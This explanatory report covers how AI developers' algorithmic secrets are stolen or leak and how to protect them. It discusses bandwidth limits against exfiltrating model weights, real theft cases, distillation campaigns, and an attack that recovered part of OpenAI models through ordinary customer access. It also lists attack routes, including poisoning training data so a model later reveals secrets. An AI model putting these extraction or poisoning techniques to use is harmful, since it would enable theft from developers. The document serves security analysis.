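# Protecting AI developers' algorithmic secrets from theft and leakage

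## What an algorithmic secret is and why it is harder to guard than a model

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique, design or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. Leading AI companies hold many such secrets. Thieves might also want these companies' finished models, which are a more familiar asset.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. During training, computers repeatedly run text through the function, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The developer then saves the final numbers, called the model's weights, as a large file. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model. The trained model depends on the data, the compute (the amount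 of calculation used to train or run a model) and the methods, meaning every choice about the shape of the function, how the data is cleaned and how the numbers are adjusted.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025 that more computation and more data, with "relatively simple algorithms", make models better at all kinds of cognitive tasks. Simple algorithms can still be expensive to find. At the same event, he discussed industrial espionage and "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He gave no example and was asking for government help at the time, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

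### Bowman's entry

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, discusses this problem in *The Checklist* (2024), a personal essay on what a developer would have to get right for advanced AI to go well. He argues that a company whose research is well ahead of public knowledge should secure its key findings so that it can stay in or near the lead, which matters to him because he thinks safety work depends on access to frontier technology. He calls securing these findings "qualitatively different from securing model weights, and potentially much more difficult". The findings often fit in a few sentences or paragraphs, so departing staff will remember them whether they mean to or not.

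Bowman is less sure when protecting algorithmic secrets starts to matter. The essay divides the future into chapters by what the best models can do. Chapter 1 is the period before AI can replace a person in any remote job. In Chapter 2 models begin to reach that level and greatly speed up AI research, and in Chapter 3 they are broadly superhuman. Bowman finds the importance of secrets unclear in Chapter 1 but expects it to be considerable in Chapter 2. Because protecting them is also hard, he would invest in it early, "if only as practice". He does not say why secrets become more important, but presumably a better method is more valuable once AI systems can build on it quickly.

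In the preceding entry, on weights, Bowman writes that the first human-level models will probably need protection against all but the most sophisticated attacks by nation-states. In the entry on secrets, he sets no such standard and names no attacker. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, picked up on this in a reply to the essay, where he took the plan to assume, in effect, that competent actors will eventually steal today's secrets. He guessed that Anthropic should assume this for now, though he called it scary. For the models themselves, however, he wanted tighter security than Bowman did, enough to hold off the best-resourced states once AI can greatly accelerate research.

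### What counts as a secret

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, is the fullest attempt to say what needs guarding. It defines an "algorithmic insight" as a novel technique, method or design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, deployability or similar qualities. The definition covers both the idea and the code that implements it, but excludes compute, raw datasets and weights. It also excludes public knowledge such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

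They sort insights by the stage of a model's life:

- **Training.** This covers the model's architecture, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which are measured relationships that let a developer predict performance from model size, data and compute.
- **Post-training.** These techniques improve a model that has already learned to predict text, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer.
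- **Inference and deployment.** These make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it.

The category boundaries are loose. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, appears under both training and deployment. Raw datasets are excluded, but the examples of data strategy include The Pile, a carefully curated dataset. Nearly every example is public, because real secrets can't be listed without revealing them.

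The stage at which a method applies matters little for protection because it reveals little about how the method might leak. One training recipe can exist in code, in internal documentation and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of the three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore look at four other properties. Size is the amount of information in the insight, which matters because a trick of a few lines is easier to remember or copy than a large engineering system. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is where the insight is stored, such as source code, slides for executives or somebody's memory, and it determines which kinds of spying would work. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product, for example from its speed or benchmark results.

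An insight is also worth more to whoever takes it if it is transferable, meaning it works across many models, types of hardware and tasks, and if it has a long shelf life. Shelf life is the time until something better replaces the insight or someone else finds it independently, which can range from weeks to years.

"Trade secret" is a much wider legal term for information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It can cover customer lists, supplier prices, weights and private datasets. Most algorithmic secrets would probably qualify too, but not all. A company that lets a valuable method circulate without reasonable precautions may lose its legal claim, even though the method is just as useful to a rival.

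### Some hard cases

The attention mechanism is the core of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. For each word in a passage, the model scores how relevant the other words are and mixes in their information accordingly. In notation this takes one line:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the text, d is the length of a row in Q or K, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025 said that an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party, even if its owner tried to keep it secret. The study finds no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. This is a judgement from examples, not a statistic,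 but attention is a very good example because it is tiny and useful almost everywhere.

RLHF is their example of what a thief could have gained by stealing an idea before publication. The thief would not have had a model to run, but could have used the technique to make each new language model they trained far more usable. The dates complicate this example. The paper they cite for the first public description appeared in 2017 and tested the idea on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI's best-known application to language models, InstructGPT, came in 2022. A thief in early 2017 would have had little to use the idea on and would have had to guess its eventual use.

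A custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reasonably count large, complex insights as harder to steal, but the pipeline's length only makes it hard to memorize. At 40 characters a line, a copy of 50,000 lines takes up 2 megabytes, less than many phone photographs.

Reasoning models work through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Once OpenAI had released one, every competitor knew that the approach worked, and the RAND study gives the concept as an example of something outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the innovation came first from OpenAI and that other developers, including his own company, had since made their own reasoning models. Customers who use the product do not see the training recipe, so a release reveals only part of the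 secret, though perhaps the part most useful to a rival deciding which approach to pursue.

Knowledge of what failed arguably counts as an algorithmic secret too. A strict reading of the definition would exclude it, since a failed experiment improves nothing, and the study's examples are all successes. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that they mean all know-how that could meaningfully speed up a third party, and a list of dead ends would do that. They mention the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported $5.6 million of compute for the final training run of its V3 model and noted that this left out earlier research and trial experiments. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the hardware serves many purposes, but they suggest that the final run is a small part of the total cost.

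Algorithmic secrets include knowledge of which experiments failed. This may be the hardest kind of secret to keep, because even an engineer who changes jobs and discloses nothing will still not repeat an experiment they watched fail.

### Two terabytes and three kilobytes

An algorithmic secret can be much smaller than a model, and so much faster to send out of a building. For example, a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes and takes about 23 days to send at 1 megabyte a second. A 500-word description of a training method is about 3 kilobytes and takes 3 milliseconds at the same speed.

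Companies can take advantage of how long it takes to copy weights out of their networks. Anthropic listed controls on outgoing bandwidth among the security measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) described the limit as a way to prevent anyone from stealing the full set of weights.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, Dean (2025) judges the protection of weights by whether it can prevent their theft in under two months. For a 2-terabyte model, a bandwidth limit alone would meet that test if it kept total outgoing traffic below roughly 0.39 megabytes a second.

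| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 1 MB per second | Time at 0.39 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 TB | 23 days | 60 days |
| Training pipeline, 50,000 lines | 2 MB | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Written recipe, 500 words | 3 KB | 3 milliseconds | 8 milliseconds |

To delay theft of the recipe for two months in the same way, the company would have to limit all its outgoing traffic to about one character every half hour. Limits on outgoing data can protect weights from theft over a network, but they don't protect algorithmic secrets.

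Dean makes the same comparison with a different unit. He counts a theft as successful if the attacker gets 1 kilobyte of the 10 most valuable kilobytes a company produced in the past month. He puts the necessary bandwidth at around a million times lower than for weights, but this is a slip, because 1 kilobyte is two billion times smaller than 2 terabytes of weights. The 10 kilobytes are his assumption, and a real month's findings might take ten or a hundred times as much text to write down, though the gap would still be enormous.

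Algorithmic secrets are also harder than weights to confine to secure locations. From the second of its five security levels, RAND's earlier framework for weights requires a company to keep them only on servers and never on laptops, which removes whole categories of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that isolating insights this completely is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. Researchers have to read about a method, argue about it and change it, so it spreads across laptops, chat messages and whiteboards. Dean assumes that around 1,000 employees have fairly broad access to such knowledge and could probably reproduce it from memory, which closing their accounts when they leave would not prevent.

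### What the thief ends up with

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a working model immediately. They can run it or adapt it with some further training, without a research programme of their own. But they still need computers, and they have only one model, which newer ones will overtake.

A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single model. But the thief needs compute, data and engineers to apply it. Someone without them might sell the method to a better-equipped buyer, or use it to close one particular gap. Fairly few actors could therefore benefit directly from methods of training large models. More could benefit from post-training and inference techniques, because many take few resources to apply, and a small team could use them to strengthen a model that is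 already free to download.

The two kinds of theft also overlap, because a model's weights reveal some of the methods used to make it. A company that loses its weights therefore loses some of its secrets even if its researchers disclose nothing, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat good protection of the weights as a precondition for protecting secrets.

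## How much a stolen method would be worth to a rival

The best-known case for guarding algorithmic secrets comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of human experts, could arrive as soon as 2027. He thought American companies were already developing the methods needed to build it, and that failing to protect those methods was "probably the most likely way in which China is able to stay competitive". He wanted strong protection for methods years before model weights, because he thought stealing GPT-4 itself would do little for China.

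His argument depends on four claims: better methods contribute about as much to AI progress as more compute does; rivals are unlikely to find the methods soon by themselves; whoever takes a method can use it; and a longer American lead leaves more room for making AI safe. Showing that methods are valuable in general isn't enough, because even a very good method is barely worth stealing if the rival will have it next month anyway.

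### Methods measured in compute

Aschenbrenner assumed that better methods make training about 3.2 times more efficient each year, or half an order of magnitude. A developer using last year's methods would need about three times the compute to match this year's model. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and thought those secrets would help a rival as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. For comparison, he guessed that US limits on selling advanced chips to China perhaps tripled Chinese developers' compute costs.

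One way to value stolen secrets is by the compute they save a rival. If methods become g times more compute-efficient each year, secrets that close a gap of t years cut the compute the rival needs by a factor of gᵗ.

| Gap the secrets close | Compute saved if methods improve 3x a year | Compute saved if methods improve 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4x | 1.8x |
| 1 year | 3x | 6x |
| 2 years | 9x | 36x |
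| 4 years | 81x | 1,296x |

At the threefold rate, secrets worth a tenfold increase in a rival's compute imply a lead of about two years, and secrets worth a 100-fold increase imply more than four. Elsewhere in the essay, though, Aschenbrenner hopes for a lead of only one or two years, which at his own rate is worth a 3- to 10-fold increase. His 100-fold figure therefore needs a breakthrough well above the trend. He did expect one, because he thought developers would soon run out of human-written text to train on, and that no amount of compute would get a rival past this "data wall" without new methods.

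Older data support the threefold rate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite measurements on language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a lead of 15 months is worth 10 times the compute, and a lead of 31 months is worth 100 times. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the RAND study, so methods and compute seem to matter about equally. The faster rate makes a given lead worth more to a thief, but it also means a stolen method goes out of date sooner.

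Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest the same but don't give a multiplier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress.

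Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so the acceleration doesn't show that OpenAI's methods became seven times as valuable. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter called gw suggests it happened because OpenAI, after struggling for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of spare compute.

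Pretraining loss also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) infers that, apart from one larger model, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. A valuation of OpenAI's secrets based on pretraining loss would therefore have given its methods for training reasoning models a value close to zero.

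Some of the measured "algorithmic" gain comes from data, which is a more awkward problem for Aschenbrenner. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The recipes alone therefore improved efficiency by only about 24% a year.

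Part of the gain from data comes from a method, since someone had to work out how to filter the web. But a thief who stole only the filtering method would still have to collect and process the text. Patel and Han's result may not hold for the largest models, as they acknowledge. Their biggest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and small models probably benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen text. They also tested only public methods, so their experiment doesn't show how much companies' secret methods are worth.

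### Would rivals find the methods anyway?

Aschenbrenner argued that an advantage would last because leading companies, which used to publish almost everything, had stopped. With academia contributing little, he expected the gap between companies, and between countries, to widen. He named reinforcement learning, self-play (a system improving by competing against itself) and synthetic data as likely sources of the next breakthrough.

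He was largely right about the source. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, only four months later and published an account of how it had trained it. R1 attempts each problem several times, and where the problem has a checkable answer, a program marks the attempts. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. Each attempt's score is its reward compared with the rest of its group:

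Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and a positive Aᵢ means the attempt earned more than the average reward. DeepSeek didn't need to steal this algorithm, because its researchers had already published it in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), seven months before o1 came out.

OpenAI has not published its recipe, so outsiders can't check how similar the two are. Still, the episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that a major breakthrough keeps its owner safely ahead for years. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of how the essay's forecasts turned out, takes R1 as evidence that methods spread through papers and reverse engineering. If a theft would have saved a rival only four months, then by the table's figures it would have been worth 1.4 to 1.8 times the rival's compute, far less than 10 times.

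But the full benefit of a method may take longer to spread than the idea. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. A commenter called nostalgebraist broke this down by company in the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was the same gain from reasoning training.

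If so, OpenAI kept much of its advantage for a year or more after everyone knew the basic idea, and closing the gap would have been worth at least 3 to 6 times the compute. This is a guess from sparse data, and the more common explanation is that AI agents sped up Anthropic's research. A third possibility, from Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, is that Anthropic had more compute for experiments.

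Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that also shows why a rival short of chips has more reason to steal. The model treats progress in methods as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. With equally good staff but a tenth of the compute, a rival would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed, since it could test fewer ideas. A stolen method gives it the results of experiments it lacked the compute to run. The exponents are assumptions, but it seems right that a shortage of chips slows the discovery of methods as well as their use.

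Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board. In her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, she called Chinese AI scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and warned against making policy as if their advances rested solely on theft. She thought Chinese companies were copying abilities from American models through distillation, but she doubted that this was the main reason they kept up. She thought other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, mattered at least as much. She didn't estimate how much each contributed, and no public evidence seems good enough to do so.

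Aschenbrenner's premise probably fails for ideas that a product release reveals, such as reasoning models, and holds better for ideas that stay hidden, such as a trick for keeping a very large training run stable.

### Whether the gain survives the move

A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method, and a thief with fewer chips may also gain less from it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Its example is mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each word. In Davidson's made-up illustration, this design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

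Measurements are also complicated because a method's gain can depend on the scale of training. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model. The new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tried them at the 2025 scale, it might find that they were only 2.5 times as efficient. A rival that still trains at the 2025 scale would get the smaller gain.

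Davidson asks whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own methods without more chips. He thinks the distortion is small for that purpose, because companies probably measure progress every few months and their compute doesn't grow much in that time. His argument doesn't apply to theft, since a thief may have a tenth of its victim's compute or less.

Patel and Han give a reason to expect a stolen method's value to vary widely between rivals. They argue that better model designs helped mainly by making bigger training runs possible, because they kept those runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming extremely slow. A developer whose runs are too small to hit those problems gains little from the solutions. A valuation of 10 to 100 times therefore suits a rival that is nearly as well equipped as the developer it steals from. China's leading developers may be well enough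 equipped for Aschenbrenner's argument to hold. DeepSeek, at least, had the engineering skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that its models rivalled American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, partly because of its own innovations.

The compute needed to build a strong model is also falling. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, assuming they ran at 40% of their peak speed, and the largest clusters are far bigger than that. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out a consequence for Plan A, a proposal for international control of AI. Plan A would have let developers publish their methods on the grounds that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If modest clusters are enough, that safeguard is weaker and a leaked method is more dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that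 Anthropic's figure covers most of its 2026 models and may leave out the most powerful ones.

### What a longer lead buys

Aschenbrenner values algorithmic secrets partly because a lead would leave time for safety work. He argues that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could take an extra six months at a critical moment to check that its most capable systems behave as intended, whereas with a lead of one or two months it would have to race. He also thinks China may be able to build larger data centres, in which case it could win with methods only as good as those of the United States.

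None of this shows that the leader would spend the time on safety. Kaplan has a similar worry about OpenAI's proposal that developers agree to limits on pretraining loss. As Lorica summarises it, companies could use the time to find better ways to train models, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Soon after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, Trent Kannegieter made a political version of the objection in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024). He feared that leaders who believed in a decisive race could justify almost anything to win it, including restrictions on foreign researchers that would stifle the collaboration safety work needs. Later models have overcome many of the AI weaknesses his essay relies on, but this point doesn't depend on them.

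Aschenbrenner answers that close races make people reckless. That is plausible, and it would make a lead useful for safety but not sufficient. It also matters whom the lead is over, because a company two years ahead of China but two months ahead of another American company is still in a close race. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to bring the leading companies into a single national project, which could slow down without a domestic competitor overtaking it. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, no such merger had happened by May 2026.

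Some people object to secrecy itself. When physicists debated in 1939 whether to publish their work on nuclear fission, Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Aschenbrenner thinks Bohr was wrong, and the episode shows how much a single finding can be worth to a rival on the wrong track. Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German scientists had made a faulty measurement and, with no published result to correct it, chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner considers that choice decisive in the failure of their project.

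The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that governments could control uranium and plutonium, while anyone can copy an algorithm. Wartime secrecy misled Germany but failed against the Soviet Union, whose spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the plutonium bomb.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the choice between spreading and restricting general improvements in AI "highly contested" and take no side. Wider access could help many more people benefit from AI, and the right choice might differ between a technique that improves medical reasoning and one that makes weapons easier to build. Aschenbrenner counters that weak security would let Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as China, take the same secrets.

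Secrecy can also directly interfere with safety. Toner told the Senate that the information governments most need, including how far companies have automated their own research, overlaps very little with trade secrets. Seven months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggested that the overlap is larger. The evaluators were free to give their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks such information is valuable to rivals, and redacting it meant that readers couldn't check the evaluators' reasoning.

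### The forecast of a leak by June 2026

Aschenbrenner warned that American companies would "leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, within 12 to 24 months of June 2024. In another passage he wrote only that this "may well" happen without better security. He never said which breakthroughs would count or how anyone would know they had leaked, so it is hard to judge whether the forecast came true.

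Toner's testimony, given two months before the period ended, lists three known thefts from AI companies and their suppliers:

- In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. These were algorithmic secrets, but the theft came before the forecast.
- Linwei Ding took confidential files from Google in 2022 and 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Much of the material concerned Google's AI chips.
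- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. This happened within the forecast period, but Toner classes it as a theft of datasets.

None of the three is a confirmed leak of a key training method to China between June 2024 and June 2026. But Toner was giving examples and didn't claim that the list was complete.

Claims of much deeper penetration are suspicions. Aschenbrenner quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. Aschenbrenner also describes gossip at San Francisco parties that created plenty of opportunities for a leak, but he doesn't trace a particular method to a particular recipient.

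Chinese developers did acquire the most important new approach of the period, the training of reasoning models. Aschenbrenner had foreseen the approach and feared that China would get it. R1 therefore partly bears out his forecast, but DeepSeek's earlier published work is a good explanation for it that involves no leak. Some secret help is still possible. Toner asked the FBI and intelligence agencies to look for Chinese companies' private emails, messages and memos about plans to take American AI technology, so as of April 2026 she evidently didn't think the public record had settled the matter.

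## How methods leave a company, and the dispute over insiders

An AI company can lose a method in five main ways, which differ in the evidence they leave.

| Route | How the method gets out | Evidence it usually leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | An insider, meaning someone with authorised access, takes files | Logs of uploads and downloads |
| Intrusion | An outsider breaks into the company's systems | Signs of a break-in, if the company looks for them |
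| Talk | Someone who knows the method mentions it, carelessly or because a skilled questioner draws it out | Usually none |
| Job changes | An employee joins a rival and remembers how things worked | A new job, which is normally lawful |
| Inference | A rival studies the product or trains its own model on the answers | Accounts and queries on the company's servers |

Prosecutors can show a jury an upload log but rarely a conversation, so the public record probably overstates copying and understates talk.

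### Copied files and break-ins

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented case of copying. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

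A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out the espionage counts in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade secret counts. He had earlier found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to the legal news service MLex.

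Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Ding was appealing his conviction by then.

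The files Ding took covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Most of this was not algorithmic secrets. The software might count, since it makes models cheaper to train, but the Justice Department doesn't describe any training recipe among the files. Ding doesn't seem to have got far with them. In a memo summarised by MLex (2026), his lawyers cited the judge's finding that he never used the documents to build a product. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, Ding copied files for about 11 months and stayed at Google for another eight.

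A case involving Elon Musk's company xAI is closer to the subject. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, for allegedly taking secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI. According to xAI's account in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), Li sold about $7 million of stock, quit three days later, and admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to cover his tracks. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes what he allegedly took as xAI's "entire code base". If that is right, it probably included training code, and xAI lost far more of its methods than Google did. Li has denied wrongdoing, and the suit was still open in June 2026.

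The leading case of intrusion is the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, which Toner counts as a theft of algorithmic secrets. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that the intruder took details from an internal online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The intruder still got some of OpenAI's methods, because researchers had discussed them in this ordinary workplace tool, but nobody has said publicly which ones. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

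### Talk and job changes

Leaks through conversation are hard to document, but people with inside knowledge of GPT-4 probably talked about its design. OpenAI withheld the model's architecture and size when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. That June, the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that it was a mixture of experts with eight parts, and in July the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much fuller description. OpenAI didn't confirm either account, and neither Hotz nor SemiAnalysis named a source. If the descriptions were right, a central design choice in the leading model of the time stayed secret for about three months after release.

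Loyal employees can give information away inadvertently, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list conference presentations and social events among the occasions when this happens. An outsider can also cause such a leak deliberately by steering a seemingly casual conversation, a technique intelligence officers call elicitation.

Researchers who change jobs take more knowledge with them than they could pass on in conversation at a party. Toner told the Senate that algorithmic secrets frequently move between companies, and between countries, in the heads of researchers. For example, Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They knew a great deal about training large language models, and using that experience was not theft.

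xAI tried to show that OpenAI had crossed the line between hiring and theft. Its suit, filed in September 2025, concerned eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* reports that xAI accused two of them of stealing source code while they were in contact with an OpenAI recruiter, but did not say that the recruiter had told them to. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and let xAI try again.

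The second version focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques, which Li understood, and that it wanted Grok 4's secrets. Lin dismissed this version in June, and xAI can't amend it again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. She wrote that asking candidates about past work is routine, and that treating it as evidence of theft could make any employer liable for an ordinary interview. OpenAI said that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

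### Studying the product

A rival can also learn from a model without contacting its developers. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary customer access to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. The attack also revealed the models' width, a design choice OpenAI had not published. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The attack recovered only a small part of each model and no training recipe.

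Distillation happens on a much larger scale. Toner describes a report in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with its models. These figures rely on Anthropic's own judgement about which interactions were attempts at distillation. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns. The White House has accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation and promised to share intelligence with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

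The rival sends the model a prompt, x, and collects its answer, y. It then adjusts its own model to make that answer more likely, by minimising

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th word or word fragment of the answer, and p is the probability that the rival's model assigns to it, given the prompt and the answer so far. The calculation uses the answer but no information about how the original developer built the model that gave it. Two models built with completely different training recipes could give the same answer, and the rival would get identical data from both.

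Distillation therefore copies a model's behaviour and reveals only part of the method behind it. The rival doesn't learn how the developer filtered its text or kept a large training run stable, so it may have to copy again when a better model comes out. But if the model displays its intermediate reasoning, the rival can see which habits the developer has trained into it, such as checking its work. The rival can also use the developer's model to grade its own model's attempts, so it doesn't have to build a good grader.

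The volume of data is another reason to doubt that distillation replaces the rest of development. Even at a generous 1,000 words each, the 16 million answers would total 16 billion words. Toner says that leading developers train on text collections of several trillion words, so the answers would make up less than 1% of even a two-trillion-word collection. They would be more useful in post-training, where a small amount of good data can matter a lot. Toner concludes that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but can't be used to steal an entire model.

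### How experts rate the routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts which methods of attack different kinds of attacker could use. Ten attended the workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed remotely, and the researchers held follow-up interviews. Their catalogue lists 44 methods, from stolen passwords to military takeover. They took most of them from RAND's earlier work on model weights and added six for algorithmic secrets:

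- former employees
- elicitation
- surveillance from outside the company
- surveillance from inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away

The first five exploit the fact that a person can remember, say or glimpse a method.

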